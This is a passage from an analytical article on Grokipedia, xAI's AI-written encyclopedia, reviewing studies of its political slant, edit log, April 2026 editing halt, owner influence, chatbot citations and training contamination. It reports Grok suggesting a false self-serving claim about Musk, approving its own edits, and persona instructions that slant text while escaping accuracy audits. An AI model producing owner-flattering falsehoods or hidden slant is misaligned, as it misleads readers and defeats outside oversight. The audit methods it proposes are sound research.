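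Nobody compared the ratings with human ones. Four models can agree because an article is slanted or because they all learned to classify similar text as slanted. To find out which explanation is right, people with different political views would have to rate a random sample of the same articles. As with sentiment, an article may also seem favourable because the politician has a good record.

### A steeper political spectrum

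Koch and Posztos studied only US politicians, but they measured Grokipedia twice, in February and in November 2026. They used a classifier to estimate the probability that each sentence's author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. An article's lean is its average conservative probability minus its average liberal probability.

In February, 89% of 572 Republicans had a Grokipedia article that leaned further right than their Wikipedia article, with an average shift of 0.126. For 590 Democrats, the average shift was almost zero, and 53% had a Grokipedia article that leaned further right. Across all 98,013 matched biographies, most of them not about US politicians, the average shift was only 0.002, so Grokipedia's prose doesn't sound conservative in general.

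The figures for the same politicians had barely changed by November, at 0.125 for Republicans and 0.000 for Democrats. The slant had therefore persisted through both the apparent rewrite in March and the release of version 0.3.

For 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, Koch and Posztos also had a score based on how they voted, from about −1 for the most liberal to +1 for the most conservative. An article's lean rose with this score in both encyclopedias, by 0.210 per point on Wikipedia and 0.437 on Grokipedia. The difference between the two articles follows roughly this formula:

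Grokipedia lean − Wikipedia lean = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

This gives a shift of 0.18 to the right for a conservative with a score of +0.5, and 0.05 to the left for a liberal with a score of −0.5. The two articles lean equally at a score of about −0.3, which is why Democrats as a group hardly moved.

Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates politicians' positions on both the left and the right instead of favouring a party, perhaps because the model writes about each politician as their supporters would. Their formula only partly supports this. Exaggeration alone would leave a politician in the exact centre unchanged, but Grokipedia moves that politician 0.067 to the right.

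They also tested whether Grokipedia favoured politicians Musk supported. Articles on 27 Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000 moved right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the samples are too small to rule out a modest effect.

The main weakness, which Koch and Posztos acknowledge, is that the classifier can't distinguish taking a side from describing one. An article that explains a conservative's views at length will contain more conservative-sounding sentences, even if the writer is neutral. Wikipedia's slope of 0.210 probably comes partly from this. Length alone doesn't explain Grokipedia's steeper slope, which was still about twice as steep as Wikipedia's among the third of pairs closest in length.

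A simpler check that did not use a language model gave the same result. Phrases typical of Republicans in Congress were more common in Grokipedia's articles on Republicans than in Wikipedia's, while the articles on Democrats did not differ in this way.

These results fit with those of Vlahos and colleagues on economic conservatives, but they asked whether an article favours the politician, while Koch and Posztos asked whether its author sounds conservative. A harsh article about a liberal could count as unfavourable in one study and conservative in the other.

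### Controversial topics, introductions and cited news

Eibl and colleagues examined topics instead of people. In November and December 2025, they downloaded the articles on abortion, cannabis legalization, climate change, gender identity, gun control and immigration. Their classifier, trained on about 360,000 newspaper articles, scored each sentence from 0 (left) to 1 (right).

Most articles in both encyclopedias scored on the left side of the scale. Grokipedia scored further right on all six topics, but the difference was statistically significant only for climate change, gender identity, gun control and immigration. Its articles on gun control and cannabis averaged about 0.6, slightly right of the midpoint.

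These results come from six pairs of articles on six topics, so they can't be generalised to either encyclopedia. The classifier was also trained on newspapers, and left-wing papers may simply write more about climate research or school shootings. It labelled as "left" a factual Grokipedia sentence about the death toll at Sandy Hook Elementary School and the outrage that followed. The finding that both encyclopedias lean left is therefore weak evidence about their fairness. The comparison between them is better supported, because both articles in a pair cover the same subject.

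Eibl and colleagues also measured emphasis. Because earlier research had found that people read only about 18% of the words on a web page, they took the first 18% of each article and scored how close to the top its left-leaning and right-leaning sentences were. On a scale from 0 to 1, the encyclopedias differed by an average of 0.07 for left-leaning sentences and 0.28 for right-leaning ones, which Grokipedia tended to place higher. Without one topic that had a difference of 0.73, the average for right-leaning sentences would be 0.19.

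Hadad and colleagues compared the introductions of Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles and found the largest differences in those about US politics. Grokipedia's introductions contained more praise and less conflict than Wikipedia's in the articles on Donald Trump, Marjorie Taylor Greene, Marco Rubio, Pete Hegseth, Steve Bannon and Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. Among the articles related to conspiracy theories, those on Rudy Giuliani, Laura Loomer and Alex Jones also contained more praise in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia.

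All of these examples are on the right, but the researchers picked them after seeing the results and didn't test whether Grokipedia treats the two parties differently. They also relied on Gemma 3 4B, a small model they chose by looking over its output. The results for politicians' articles are more convincing because they come from larger samples and stronger judges.

To measure the slant of sources, Yasseri and Mohammadi scored each cited news outlet from −1 (left) to +1 (right) and averaged the scores for each article, counting an outlet each time the article cited it. Where Grokipedia's text was close to Wikipedia's, the averages were nearly the same. Where the texts diverged, Grokipedia's sources were further right, especially in articles on religion, history, languages and business. Even there, most of the news outlets it cited leaned left.

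The scores reflect US politics, so they may not suit an article on Indian history. An article can also cite a conservative newspaper to criticise it.

A leftward average on Wikipedia might reflect its editors' preferences or real differences in the quality of outlets. AllSides found that Wikipedia's editors rated 22 of 29 right-leaning outlets generally unreliable or worse, and 84% of left-leaning outlets generally reliable. Which explanation is right depends on how accurate those outlets are.

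### Changing the slant without changing the accuracy

The studies of Grokipedia can't show how easily someone could deliberately slant an AI-written encyclopedia, because xAI hasn't published its instructions to Grok. Saeed and Razniewski tested this with LLMpedia by giving three models different personas, or instructions to write from a certain point of view. With the left-leaning persona, a model had to emphasize structural inequality and marginalized perspectives. With the conservative one, it had to emphasize traditional values and established institutions, and with the neutral one, it had to stick to evidence and acknowledge uncertainty.

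The models wrote about Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia, the US civil rights movement and ancient Babylon. For each model and topic, Saeed and Razniewski took 30 subjects that all three personas had covered and counted words from fixed lists. One list had words critical of colonialism, such as "exploitation", "plunder" and "massacre", and another had favourable words, such as "modernization" and "prosperity". Of 648 comparisons between personas, 37 showed a clear difference after a strict correction for the number of tests.

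On Dutch colonization, the left-leaning persona used more critical words than the conservative persona (3.5 per thousand against 2.1) and fewer favourable ones (2.4 against 3.8). On civil rights, the slant was in selection and emphasis. The left-leaning persona wrote more about Malcolm X and grassroots organisers such as Bayard Rustin, while the conservative persona wrote more about Abraham Lincoln, John F. Kennedy and Congress.

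The personas also changed how some models organised an article. When GPT-5-mini wrote about the same subject under two personas, the articles had almost no section headings in common. Llama-3.3-70B kept most of the headings and changed the text beneath them.

Yet precision differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between personas for the same model and topic, so an accuracy audit would have given all three versions similar scores. The difference isn't always trivial, though. Llama's precision on civil rights was 95.1% with the conservative persona and 97.3% with the left-leaning one, which means that 4.9% and 2.7% of settled claims were false. Each figure comes from fewer than 100 articles, so the difference may be due to chance.

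As in the study of Britannica, a high word-list count here can indicate thorough coverage instead of slant. The neutral persona used more of both the progressive and conservative civil rights vocabulary than some political personas did, probably because a full account of the movement needs both.

Framing can affect readers even when the facts are right. *To wiki, perchance to groki* (Bayer and Mitchsavl, 2026) cites a study by Shu and colleagues in which people read either Wikipedia's accounts or factually accurate GPT-4o summaries of the Seattle General Strike and the 1968 student strikes led by the Third World Liberation Front. Those who read the AI summaries came away with more liberal opinions, although nobody had told the model to take a side. Summaries with a deliberately liberal framing moved readers of every ideology to the left, while conservative ones mainly moved readers who were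 already conservative.

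## Who controls the text and whether outsiders can see changes

A few sentences of instructions changed LLMpedia's slant but barely affected its accuracy scores. So readers of an AI-written encyclopedia have reason to ask who writes its instructions and whether anyone outside the company would notice if they changed.

Editorial control consists of setting the instructions writers follow, choosing which sources they may use, approving changes, and keeping or altering the record of past changes. Someone who holds all four powers can rewrite an article and remove the evidence that it changed.

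| Power | Britannica | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting instructions | The company's editors | Volunteers, through public discussion | xAI, in instructions it hasn't published |
| Choosing sources | Staff editors and commissioned experts | Volunteers, partly through the perennial sources list | xAI and Grok, with no published list |
| Approving changes | Staff editors | Almost anyone can make a change, and other editors can undo it | Grok |
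| Keeping the record | The company, which shows a brief history of each article | Public revision history, from which administrators can hide versions | xAI |

Encyclopædia Britannica also holds all four powers over its own work, so central control isn't new. But it names its editors and many of its authors, who risk their reputations if an article is bad. Grok has no reputation of that kind, and xAI doesn't name anyone responsible for particular articles.

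Wikipedia divides control over its text, though not equally. Administrators, who are experienced volunteers chosen by other editors, can lock pages, block users and hide old versions that contain libel or private information. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the servers, can overrule the volunteers but rarely does.

One of xAI's unpublished instructions may have leaked into Grokipedia's articles. Jason Koebler of 404 Media noticed that some pages contained stray text such as "Wait, no, can't cite Wiki". If xAI told Grok not to cite Wikipedia, that would explain why Grokipedia cited it so rarely despite copying so much from it.

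### What the edit log records

Grokipedia 0.1 had no feature for viewing edits, according to PolitiFact, although some articles adapted from Wikipedia listed Grok's changes to the original. By December 2025, each article had a log of suggested edits. In *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*, Hart (2025) found that the log gave the time of each suggestion, Grok's decision and its often convoluted reasons. Readers had to scroll through the log in a tiny pop-up, and it didn't show where Grok had changed the article.

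Wikipedia's revision history keeps the text of each version, but Grokipedia's log keeps only requests and verdicts. If xAI changes an article without a request, the change may not appear in the log.

Even so, the log was the best public evidence of how Grok edits. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University collected entries from Grokipedia's public feed of edits between October 2025 and January 2026. Using those entries, CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reported that Grok's suggestions to itself rose sharply in December, overtook those from people, and eventually made up more than three-quarters of the total. Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of people's.

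Those acceptance rates don't suggest that Grok favoured its own suggestions, but they also don't show that it checked them well. Grok both made and judged these suggestions, so an error that led to a bad suggestion could also lead Grok to approve it. On 31 January, a day after the US government released more files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok suggested adding to Musk's article that the files had never mentioned Musk, although they had mentioned him several times. CJR doesn't report whether Grok accepted the suggestion.

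Grok did sometimes reject its own proposed edits. For example, it proposed adding to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's article that she had refused an interview with a Fox News host, then rejected the addition as too minor.

The median suggestion to Grokipedia received a decision in about three minutes, according to Tow data cited by DiResta and Robertson. That speed doesn't necessarily mean the review was careless, because language models process text quickly, and changes to most Wikipedia articles appear immediately. But someone who disagrees with a change on Grokipedia can only submit another suggestion to Grok, while Wikipedia editors can undo changes themselves.

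### The halt in April 2026

DiResta, who studies online influence at Georgetown University, noticed in the summer of 2026 that some suggestions had been waiting for more than six weeks. She and Robertson, a research scientist at Stanford, first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects. They suggested a simple update to the article on SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which had first sold shares to the public on 12 June. Other users had already suggested the same update, some the day after the sale, and were still waiting.

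To find out how widespread the problem was, the two researchers needed a list of popular articles, which Grokipedia doesn't provide. They typed the 10,000 most common words in its titles into the search box, which suggests the most-viewed pages containing each word. This gave them over 300,000 pages. Their analysis covered 34,519 pages with at least one suggested edit, and 225,496 suggestions in total.

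They found no decisions on suggestions from the previous three months. On the article about ChatGPT, Grok had approved 12 suggestions on 24 April, the day people submitted them, but had not decided any of the later ones. Decisions had also stopped on large political articles and on one about a second-division football club, so the subject matter couldn't explain the halt. In all, 13,002 suggestions were waiting for a decision.

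Most of that backlog may have built up before the halt. DiResta and Robertson report that people submitted an average of 216 suggestions a week after April, which comes to just over 3,000 by early August. If both figures cover the same pages, nearly 10,000 of the waiting suggestions came in before decisions stopped, so the review system was probably falling behind before it failed completely.

Other parts of the system had also stopped earlier.

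| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Between 12 January and 5 March | The public feed of edits stopped working |
| 14 March | xAI apparently rewrote the whole encyclopedia |
| March to mid-April | Grok's automated accounts stopped suggesting edits, in stages |
| About 24 April | Grok stopped deciding on suggestions |
| September | Editing resumed |

Grok's accounts made 57.8% of the suggestions in the sample. The Tow Center found a higher share, more than three-quarters, perhaps because its figure covers the period after Grok's suggestions surged, while this later sample also includes the first weeks, when people made most of the suggestions.

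DiResta and Robertson argue that spam didn't cause the halt. They note that 97% of submissions were tagged as updates to information, and that Grok had previously approved 76.5% of these. The tag is weak evidence, since a false or politically motivated change can also have it, and the Tow Center did find spam and vandalism in the log. The approval rate is better evidence, as is the drop in submissions after April, since a flood of spam would have increased them.

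The halt mattered most to people whose biographies contained false statements, because they lost their only way to request corrections through the site. It also wasted the work of a few very active contributors. Thirteen people had made 42.6% of all human suggestions, and the busiest had submitted more than 8,000. One frequent contributor wrote that someone he identified as an xAI employee had acknowledged the problem but couldn't say when it would end.

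### Accepted edits relabelled as rejected

The rewrite of 14 March also damaged the log. It removed passages that earlier suggestions referred to, and the software then changed many old approvals to "rejected" and added an error message. DiResta and Robertson discovered this by comparing the live log with the Tow Center's older copy.

Grokipedia's article on the British actress Prunella Scales had ten approved suggestions from the site's first week. Nine of them now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include the suggested changes. The live log alone would give an approval rate of 10% for this article, when the original rate was 100%.

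This looks like a software fault, not an attempt to hide anything. Either way, only the Tow Center's copy showed that the record had changed, so an auditor who wants to use the log should save it at regular intervals.

### How archived copies showed that the text had stopped changing

xAI could have changed articles without logging the changes, even while the log was frozen. DiResta and Robertson checked for this using the Wayback Machine, a public archive of dated copies of web pages. They found about 480 Grokipedia articles with copies from both before and after 24 April, and the main text hadn't changed in any of them.

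If 0.6% of all articles had changed, a random sample of 480 would have had about a 5% chance of missing every one. Widespread editing is therefore very unlikely, but 0.6% of six million articles is still 36,000. The sample also wasn't random. The Wayback Machine saves well-known pages more often, and those pages are the most likely to need updating, so finding no changes among them is stronger evidence of a general halt in editing than finding none among pages about obscure villages.

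Comparing two copies can miss a change that xAI made and reversed between the two dates. It also can't show why the text stopped changing, which xAI did not publicly explain.

In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta disputed the claim in Grokipedia's article about her that her former research team had censored 22 million tweets. This dispute could have made her more inclined to look for faults, but it is unlikely to have affected this finding, because anyone could check the dates in the log, and users on Reddit and X had independently complained about the same delay. She has also praised parts of Grokipedia, and said on a Lawfare podcast that she didn't think it was a terrible product.

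### Since editing resumed

The Verge reported on 29 September that Grokipedia was updating again, a day before version 0.3 appeared. According to IT之家, the new home page lists the latest edits, and a rebuilt live-edits page shows more edits at once. These changes restored the public feed that had disappeared by March.

The site was still online and accepting suggestions in early December. Adair, writing in November, found its articles often out of date. Nobody appears to have published a study of the log since the restart, so it isn't clear whether Grok processed the old suggestions or whether xAI corrected the verdicts that the rewrite had changed.

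The new feed helps readers see what Grok is doing now, but it isn't a revision history, so they can't use it to recover what an article contained in, say, January 2026. Outsiders depend on copies that other people made. Triedman and Mantzarlis published a full copy of version 0.1, which is the best baseline for later comparisons. In *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News*, Savage (2026) returned to the invented claims about him and linked to an archived copy of the article so that readers could still see them.

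### Articles about Musk and his companies

Musk has openly directed Grokipedia's general approach, including its reworking of Wikipedia's top articles, and he postponed the launch to remove what he called propaganda. It is harder to establish whether anyone has instructed Grok on how to write about Musk, his companies or the disputes he has joined.

Soon after the launch, journalists found many passages that seemed to favour Musk or his views. Built In's *Elon Musk Just Released His Own ‘Anti-Woke’ Wikipedia* quoted the article on Musk, which said his public persona "blends innovative visionary with irreverent provocateur". NBC News noticed that the article didn't mention his gesture at a Donald Trump inauguration event in January 2025, which many people saw as a Nazi salute and which Wikipedia's article covers. *Time* found that it sometimes described him in rapturous terms and played down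 controversies. Futurism reported that the article on Tesla's Cybertruck promoted the vehicle and criticised its press coverage. Reviewers also found that articles on gender identity, a subject Musk is outspoken about, expressed views similar to his.

A *New York Times* analysis cited by CJR found that Musk had manipulated the Grok chatbot's answers case by case. This shows that he has influenced the model, but not that he gave instructions for any Grokipedia article. Ryan McGrady, a researcher at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told CJR that Grokipedia was "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project", but CJR considers it unclear how much Musk can affect Grok's decisions.

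An article can resemble the owner's views without any instruction to favour him. Grok's suggested edits seem to draw on news and trending topics on X, where Musk and his admirers post constantly. Grokipedia also cites company websites more than Wikipedia does, so its articles on other carmakers may be just as promotional. Its articles on politicians are favourable on average, and a model that writes favourably about most people will do the same for Musk. His supporters can also submit suggestions. In the log for Musk's article, Hart found many suggestions about how to refer to his transgender daughter, and described Grok's decisions in general as inconsistent.

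Savage similarly inferred a cause from the output when he concluded that Grok's algorithm was pushing it to find conservative criticism of him. He may be right, but an instruction to include a controversies section in every biography could have produced the same inventions, since Grok would have had to fill the section. If so, biographies of conservatives should contain invented criticism from the left, and an auditor could check whether they do.

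### A test for favouritism towards the owner

A proper test would start with a list of subjects linked to Musk, chosen before anyone reads the articles. The list would include his companies, their products, their main rivals and the public disputes he has joined. Each subject needs several matched controls, such as other carmakers for Tesla and other rich founders for Musk. The controls should have Wikipedia articles of similar length and popularity, and should have received a similar amount of criticism in the press.

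People with different political views would then rate every article in both encyclopedias from −2 (hostile) to +2 (flattering), without knowing which encyclopedia it came from. Articles about Musk's rivals need a separate analysis, because favouritism towards him would make them more hostile. Here are some invented averages for the other subjects.

| | Grokipedia | Wikipedia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
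| Subjects linked to Musk | +0.9 | −0.1 | 1.0 |
| Matched controls | +0.5 | +0.1 | 0.4 |

Grokipedia is 1.0 point more flattering than Wikipedia about Musk, but 0.4 of that is its usual tone, since it is also 0.4 points more flattering about the controls. The remaining 0.6 is specific to him. Comparing only the articles about Musk would have made the whole 1.0 look like favouritism.

The sample has to be large enough to distinguish an effect of this size from chance. If the differences between paired articles have a standard deviation of s, then with n₁ linked subjects and n₂ controls the margin of error is

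1.96 × s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

With a standard deviation of 0.8, 40 linked subjects and 120 controls, the margin of error is about 0.29 points. With only ten linked subjects, it rises to about 0.52, so the 0.6-point difference in the example would be barely detectable. Articles on Tesla and its models also repeat one another, so the real margin would be wider.

Dated copies of articles provide a second kind of evidence about whether Musk influences Grokipedia. When he first comments on a dispute, an auditor can compare Grokipedia's article from before and after that date, and do the same for similar disputes he ignored. Wikipedia's changes over the same period show how far new reporting alone would have moved the text. If Grokipedia's articles repeatedly moved towards Musk's position after he commented, and neither Wikipedia's articles nor Grokipedia's articles on the ignored disputes did, influence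 would be a much better explanation than coincidence.

The halt can be used to check this method. Grokipedia's text appears not to have changed from late April until September 2026, so a comment Musk made in June can't have changed an article by July. If the method shows an effect in those months, something is wrong with the ratings or the controls.

Even a clear result wouldn't prove that Musk gave an order, because his posts on X could have reached the articles as ordinary source material. The auditor could look for this by checking which sources Grok added with each change. They could also have the public version of Grok write about the same subjects under neutral instructions. If those articles favoured Musk just as much, the favouritism would probably come from the model or its sources, not from special instructions for the encyclopedia. Only xAI's internal documents could settle whether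 Musk gave an order.

Koch and Posztos used a small version of this design when they compared Republicans in races with and without money from Musk's political action committee, but the results were inconclusive.

### Ruwiki, an encyclopedia changed to fit Russian law

Ruwiki is a better-documented case of a controlling party changing an encyclopedia. It is a fork of Russian Wikipedia, a copy that its owners edit separately. Vladimir Medeyko, a former head of Wikimedia's Russian chapter, launched it in 2023. Its editors have changed the copied articles to conform to Russian law, which restricts what people can publish about subjects including the war in Ukraine.

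*Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 1.9 million articles in Ruwiki and Russian Wikipedia. It uses the articles' text and categories, the places they concern and the timing of edits to identify what Ruwiki's editors changed. It then groups the manipulated material by topic and estimates the size of each group.

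A fork makes this kind of study much easier because both encyclopedias start from the same text, so an auditor can look directly at the passages that differ. The comparison must use the version of Wikipedia that the fork copied, or later additions to Wikipedia will look like deletions by the fork. The same kind of change across many articles on a topic indicates a policy, while a single altered sentence may reflect an editor's taste.

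The method works less well on Grokipedia. Grok often rewrites whole articles, so most differences from Wikipedia are ordinary rewording and the politically important ones are hard to isolate. The legal motive for Ruwiki's changes is also known, whereas xAI keeps its instructions secret.

In October 2025, the Russian news site Meduza compared a few articles across Grokipedia, Ruwiki and Wikipedia. It found Grokipedia's account of the war in Ukraine less openly propagandistic than Ruwiki's but more sympathetic to Russian talking points than Wikipedia's. Grokipedia's article on Vladimir Putin was less fawning than Ruwiki's but left out important negative information.

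### Criticism of Wikipedia's governance

Wikipedia's critics argue that some people control it too, and that readers don't know who they are. Almost a million people edit it each year, according to CJR, but most make few edits. Matei and Britt (2017), in *Structural Differentiation in Social Media*, found that 1% of editors had contributed about 77% of the content in Wikipedia's first decade. Contributing a lot doesn't by itself give an editor control, since others can undo the work, but it does bring experience with the rules, which helps in arguments against newcomers.

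A small group can take over a whole language edition of Wikipedia. A report that the Wikimedia Foundation commissioned in 2021 concluded that a group of administrators had controlled Croatian Wikipedia for about a decade and used it to promote nationalist distortions of history. The revision history was public throughout, so investigators could reconstruct what had happened, but this didn't stop the administrators, because they could block people who objected. English Wikipedia has many more editors and is much harder to take over, though some neglected articles may have only one or two people watching them.

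Sanger has made the most detailed proposals for reform. In his "Nine Theses" of 2025, he called for Wikipedia to allow competing articles on the same subject, abolish its blacklists of sources, let the public rate articles and create an elected legislature. He also wanted its most powerful users to give their real names. He found that only 14.5% of the 62 accounts with the highest levels of authority did so.

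In 2026 he tried to start a group on Wikipedia for "intellectual diversity" and asked his followers to join in changing the site's rules. Wikipedia's editors banned him. Britta Gustafson, who has edited Wikipedia since its first months, defended the ban in Techdirt. She argued that the way he promoted the group, not the proposal itself, broke rules meant to keep discussions fair. In her view, the existing rules allow balanced articles on controversial subjects, and writing them takes research and patience. She also admitted that many articles she works on have glaring gaps in neutrality and verifiability.

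The rule against recruiting supporters is useful because it stops celebrities from winning arguments by sending in fans, but it also protects the current majority. If conservatives are scarce among the editors, as Sanger believes, they can't easily fix that by inviting more conservatives to a debate. Competing articles would avoid the need for a majority, although editors would then have to argue over which version readers saw first.

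In August 2025, James Comer and Nancy Mace, Republicans on the US House Oversight Committee, took up some of these complaints. They opened an inquiry into organised attempts to manipulate Wikipedia, especially on Israel and in favour of Russia. They asked the Wikimedia Foundation for records, including identifying details of editors disciplined by the Arbitration Committee, Wikipedia's highest panel for disputes. The foundation replied that it welcomed the chance to answer the committee's questions.

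The Wikipedian's *The World According to Grok* describes Wikipedia as one of several targets of a far-right movement, along with universities and the mainstream media. That may explain the timing of the inquiry, but organised manipulation is a real problem regardless of who raises it.

Real names would help expose conflicts of interest. Wikipedia's logs show everything a pseudonymous administrator does on the site, but not whether a company or government is paying for it. But publishing names would also endanger volunteers. Belarusian police arrested Mark Bernstein, a prolific editor of Russian Wikipedia, in March 2022 after his personal details appeared online. As a compromise, administrators could disclose their identities and paid work confidentially to an independent body, which would have to keep those records safe from governments.

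## How errors pass into chatbots and later models

A false statement in an encyclopedia can reach people who never open it, because chatbots use encyclopedias in two ways. In retrieval, a chatbot searches the web while answering a question and writes its answer from the pages it finds. In training, a developer includes the encyclopedia in the text a new model learns from, and the model may later repeat the statement without looking anything up.

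If someone corrects a page, a chatbot that retrieves it should soon get the corrected version, but a model trained on the old version may keep repeating the error until its developer trains a new model. Retrieval also usually leaves a citation that outsiders can count, while training does not, so there is much better evidence about chatbots retrieving Grokipedia than about models being trained on it.

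### Chatbots that cite Grokipedia

In January 2026, the *Guardian* asked GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest model, more than a dozen questions. The answers cited Grokipedia nine times, according to 80 Level's *Tests Show That ChatGPT Uses Elon Musk's AI Encyclopedia as Source*. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* names two of the subjects as the Iranian government's ties to the telecommunications company MTN-Irancell and Richard Evans, the historian who had found several false statements in Grokipedia's article about him.

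The Free Press Journal's *Is Wikipedia's End Near?* reports that GPT-5.2 didn't cite Grokipedia on some famous controversies, including alleged media bias against Donald Trump and misinformation about the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Many other websites cover those subjects, while Grokipedia may have one of the few detailed pages on an obscure subject. The *Guardian* asked only a few questions, which it chose itself, so the nine citations don't show how often ChatGPT relies on Grokipedia.

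OpenAI replied that ChatGPT searches a broad range of public sources and applies safety filters against links associated with severe harms. Those filters aren't designed to catch errors such as an invented award in a biography.

The Verge then looked at other chatbots, using figures from Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools. Storyboard18 summarises the counts:

| AI tool | Answers citing Grokipedia |
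|---|---|
| ChatGPT | over 263,000 |
| Google Gemini | about 8,600 |
| Microsoft Copilot | about 7,700 |
| Google AI Overviews | 567 |
| Perplexity | 2 |

The ChatGPT figure comes from 13.6 million prompts, so about 1.9% of the answers cited Grokipedia. About 21% cited English Wikipedia. The counts for the other tools can't be turned into rates without the number of prompts for each.

Jim Yu, who runs the analytics firm BrightEdge, told The Verge that ChatGPT often lists Grokipedia among its first sources, while AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, usually cite it as one of several (beSpacific, *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*). Yu said both tools use it mainly for definitions and other non-sensitive lookups.

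Most audits of Grokipedia have studied politicians, controversies or Wikipedia's most-edited articles. If chatbots mainly cite its pages on obscure subjects, those audits have tested the wrong articles for estimating what chatbot users are told. An auditor could instead randomly sample the roughly 95,000 Grokipedia pages that ChatGPT cited in the Ahrefs data, giving more weight to pages it cited more often.

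### What the citation counts measure

The largest published count is in Law's *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia: 5x the Pages, 70x the Citations, 1615x the Traffic* (Ahrefs, March 2026). Law, Ahrefs' director of content marketing, counted 356,200 citations of Grokipedia and 24,914,778 of Wikipedia, a ratio of 1 to 70. The figures come from Brand Radar, an Ahrefs product that stores millions of prompts and six AI tools' answers to them.

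Law doesn't report how many prompts the count covered or when Ahrefs ran them. Twice as many prompts would produce roughly twice as many citations, so the 356,200 figure means little on its own. The ratio is more useful, but it depends on how well Ahrefs' prompts match what people ask.

The gap between Wikipedia and Grokipedia also depends on the tool. In the January figures, Wikipedia appeared in only 11 times as many ChatGPT answers as Grokipedia. Law found that most of Wikipedia's citations came from AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's chat-style search. AI Overviews rely heavily on ordinary search rankings, and Grokipedia ranks much lower than Wikipedia.

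These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Profound, a marketing firm, which estimated that Grokipedia received 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's citations per day. If 1.9% of answers cited Grokipedia once and each answer had ten citations, its share of citations would be 0.19%, about ten times Profound's upper figure. The two companies probably used very different prompts.

Law also calculated 0.48 citations per page for Grokipedia and 6.69 for Wikipedia, a 14-fold difference. But these averages cover only the pages Ahrefs had found, 737,930 for Grokipedia and 3.7 million for Wikipedia. If they covered all the articles the two encyclopedias had that month (5.6 million and 7.1 million), they would be 0.06 and 3.5, a 55-fold difference.

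Citations of Grokipedia had already started to fall by then. Malte Landwehr of Peec AI, another analytics company, found that ChatGPT, AI Mode and AI Overviews all began recommending it less in late January or early February, just as it lost visibility in Google's search results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Seeing Decline In Google Search Visibility* (2026) reported this finding, and the site's *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility* (2026) described a further decline in April. Grokipedia's lower search ranking is a likely cause, because a chatbot can cite only what its search returns.

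How often chatbots cite a source also changes for reasons unrelated to Grokipedia. seoClarity, a search-marketing company, found that ChatGPT began citing outside sources much less in March 2026, then returned towards its earlier level in May. In August, Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell within days, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). Nobody appears to have published a later count comparable to Law's, so Grokipedia's current share is unknown.

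Citations can overstate or understate a page's influence. A chatbot may cite a page for a correct date and ignore the false sentence beside it. It may also use a page without crediting it, as ChatGPT allegedly did, according to heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia*. To measure the spread of errors directly, an auditor would collect false claims from Grokipedia, ask chatbots about them, and then repeat the questions with Grokipedia blocked from the search. Grokipedia's contribution would be the difference in how often the chatbots repeat the false claims.

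Such a test would also show the harm of leaving errors in place. In mid-2026, when xAI wasn't acting on corrections, DiResta and Robertson warned that Grokipedia's frozen text could put outdated information into chatbots' answers.

### Training on encyclopedias

Developers have trained language models on Wikipedia for years, and have often repeated its articles more than other text. *Epistemic Substitution* notes that Wikipedia contributed about 3 billion tokens to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and made up 3% of the weighted training mix. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so about 9 billion came from Wikipedia, which means the model went through it about three times. Meta reported a share of 4.5% for its first LLaMA model in 2023. Companies now rarely publish these figures, and xAI hasn't disclosed what it trains Grok on.

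Grokipedia may contain more text than Wikipedia. In a random sample of 100,000 article pairs, Law found that Grokipedia's articles averaged 3,942 words. If all six million of its articles averaged that length, Grokipedia would have about 24 billion words, compared with roughly 5 billion in English Wikipedia. The sample may overrepresent prominent subjects with long articles, so the real total could be much lower. Still, a developer who trained a model on both sites, weighting every word equally, might use more text from Grokipedia than from Wikipedia.

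It is hard to prove from outside that a model was trained on Grokipedia. A model that can complete a sentence from Grokipedia may have learned it from Wikipedia, since Grok copied so much of Wikipedia's text. If the model repeats a false detail found in Grokipedia, it may have produced that detail independently, because language models trained on similar text tend to make similar guesses.

An auditor could get around this with tracer claims, which are false statements that appeared in Grokipedia and nowhere else. For example, the auditor could turn 200 of them into multiple-choice questions with four options and test models on them with web search switched off. Models trained before Grokipedia opened in October 2025 can't have been trained on it, so they show how often a model picks the false option by guessing. If they pick it 27% of the time and a newer model picks it 45% of the time, the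 18-percentage-point difference is about twice the margin of error.

Even that result wouldn't show that the developer had collected Grokipedia itself, because another website could have copied the claims first. Savage and Adair have described their invented biographical details in published articles, so those details no longer work as tracers. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test like this for Grokipedia.

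### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) demonstrated it in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* and traced it to three kinds of error that build up over successive generations.

The main error comes from sampling. Suppose one text in every thousand mentions a rare fact, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 texts to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the successor has no way to learn the fact, and neither does any later model in the chain. A fact that appears in one text in ten is almost certain to be passed on.

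The other two errors arise because a model can't represent its training data exactly and because training doesn't find the best possible version of the model. Each generation of models learns the previous one's mistakes and adds its own.

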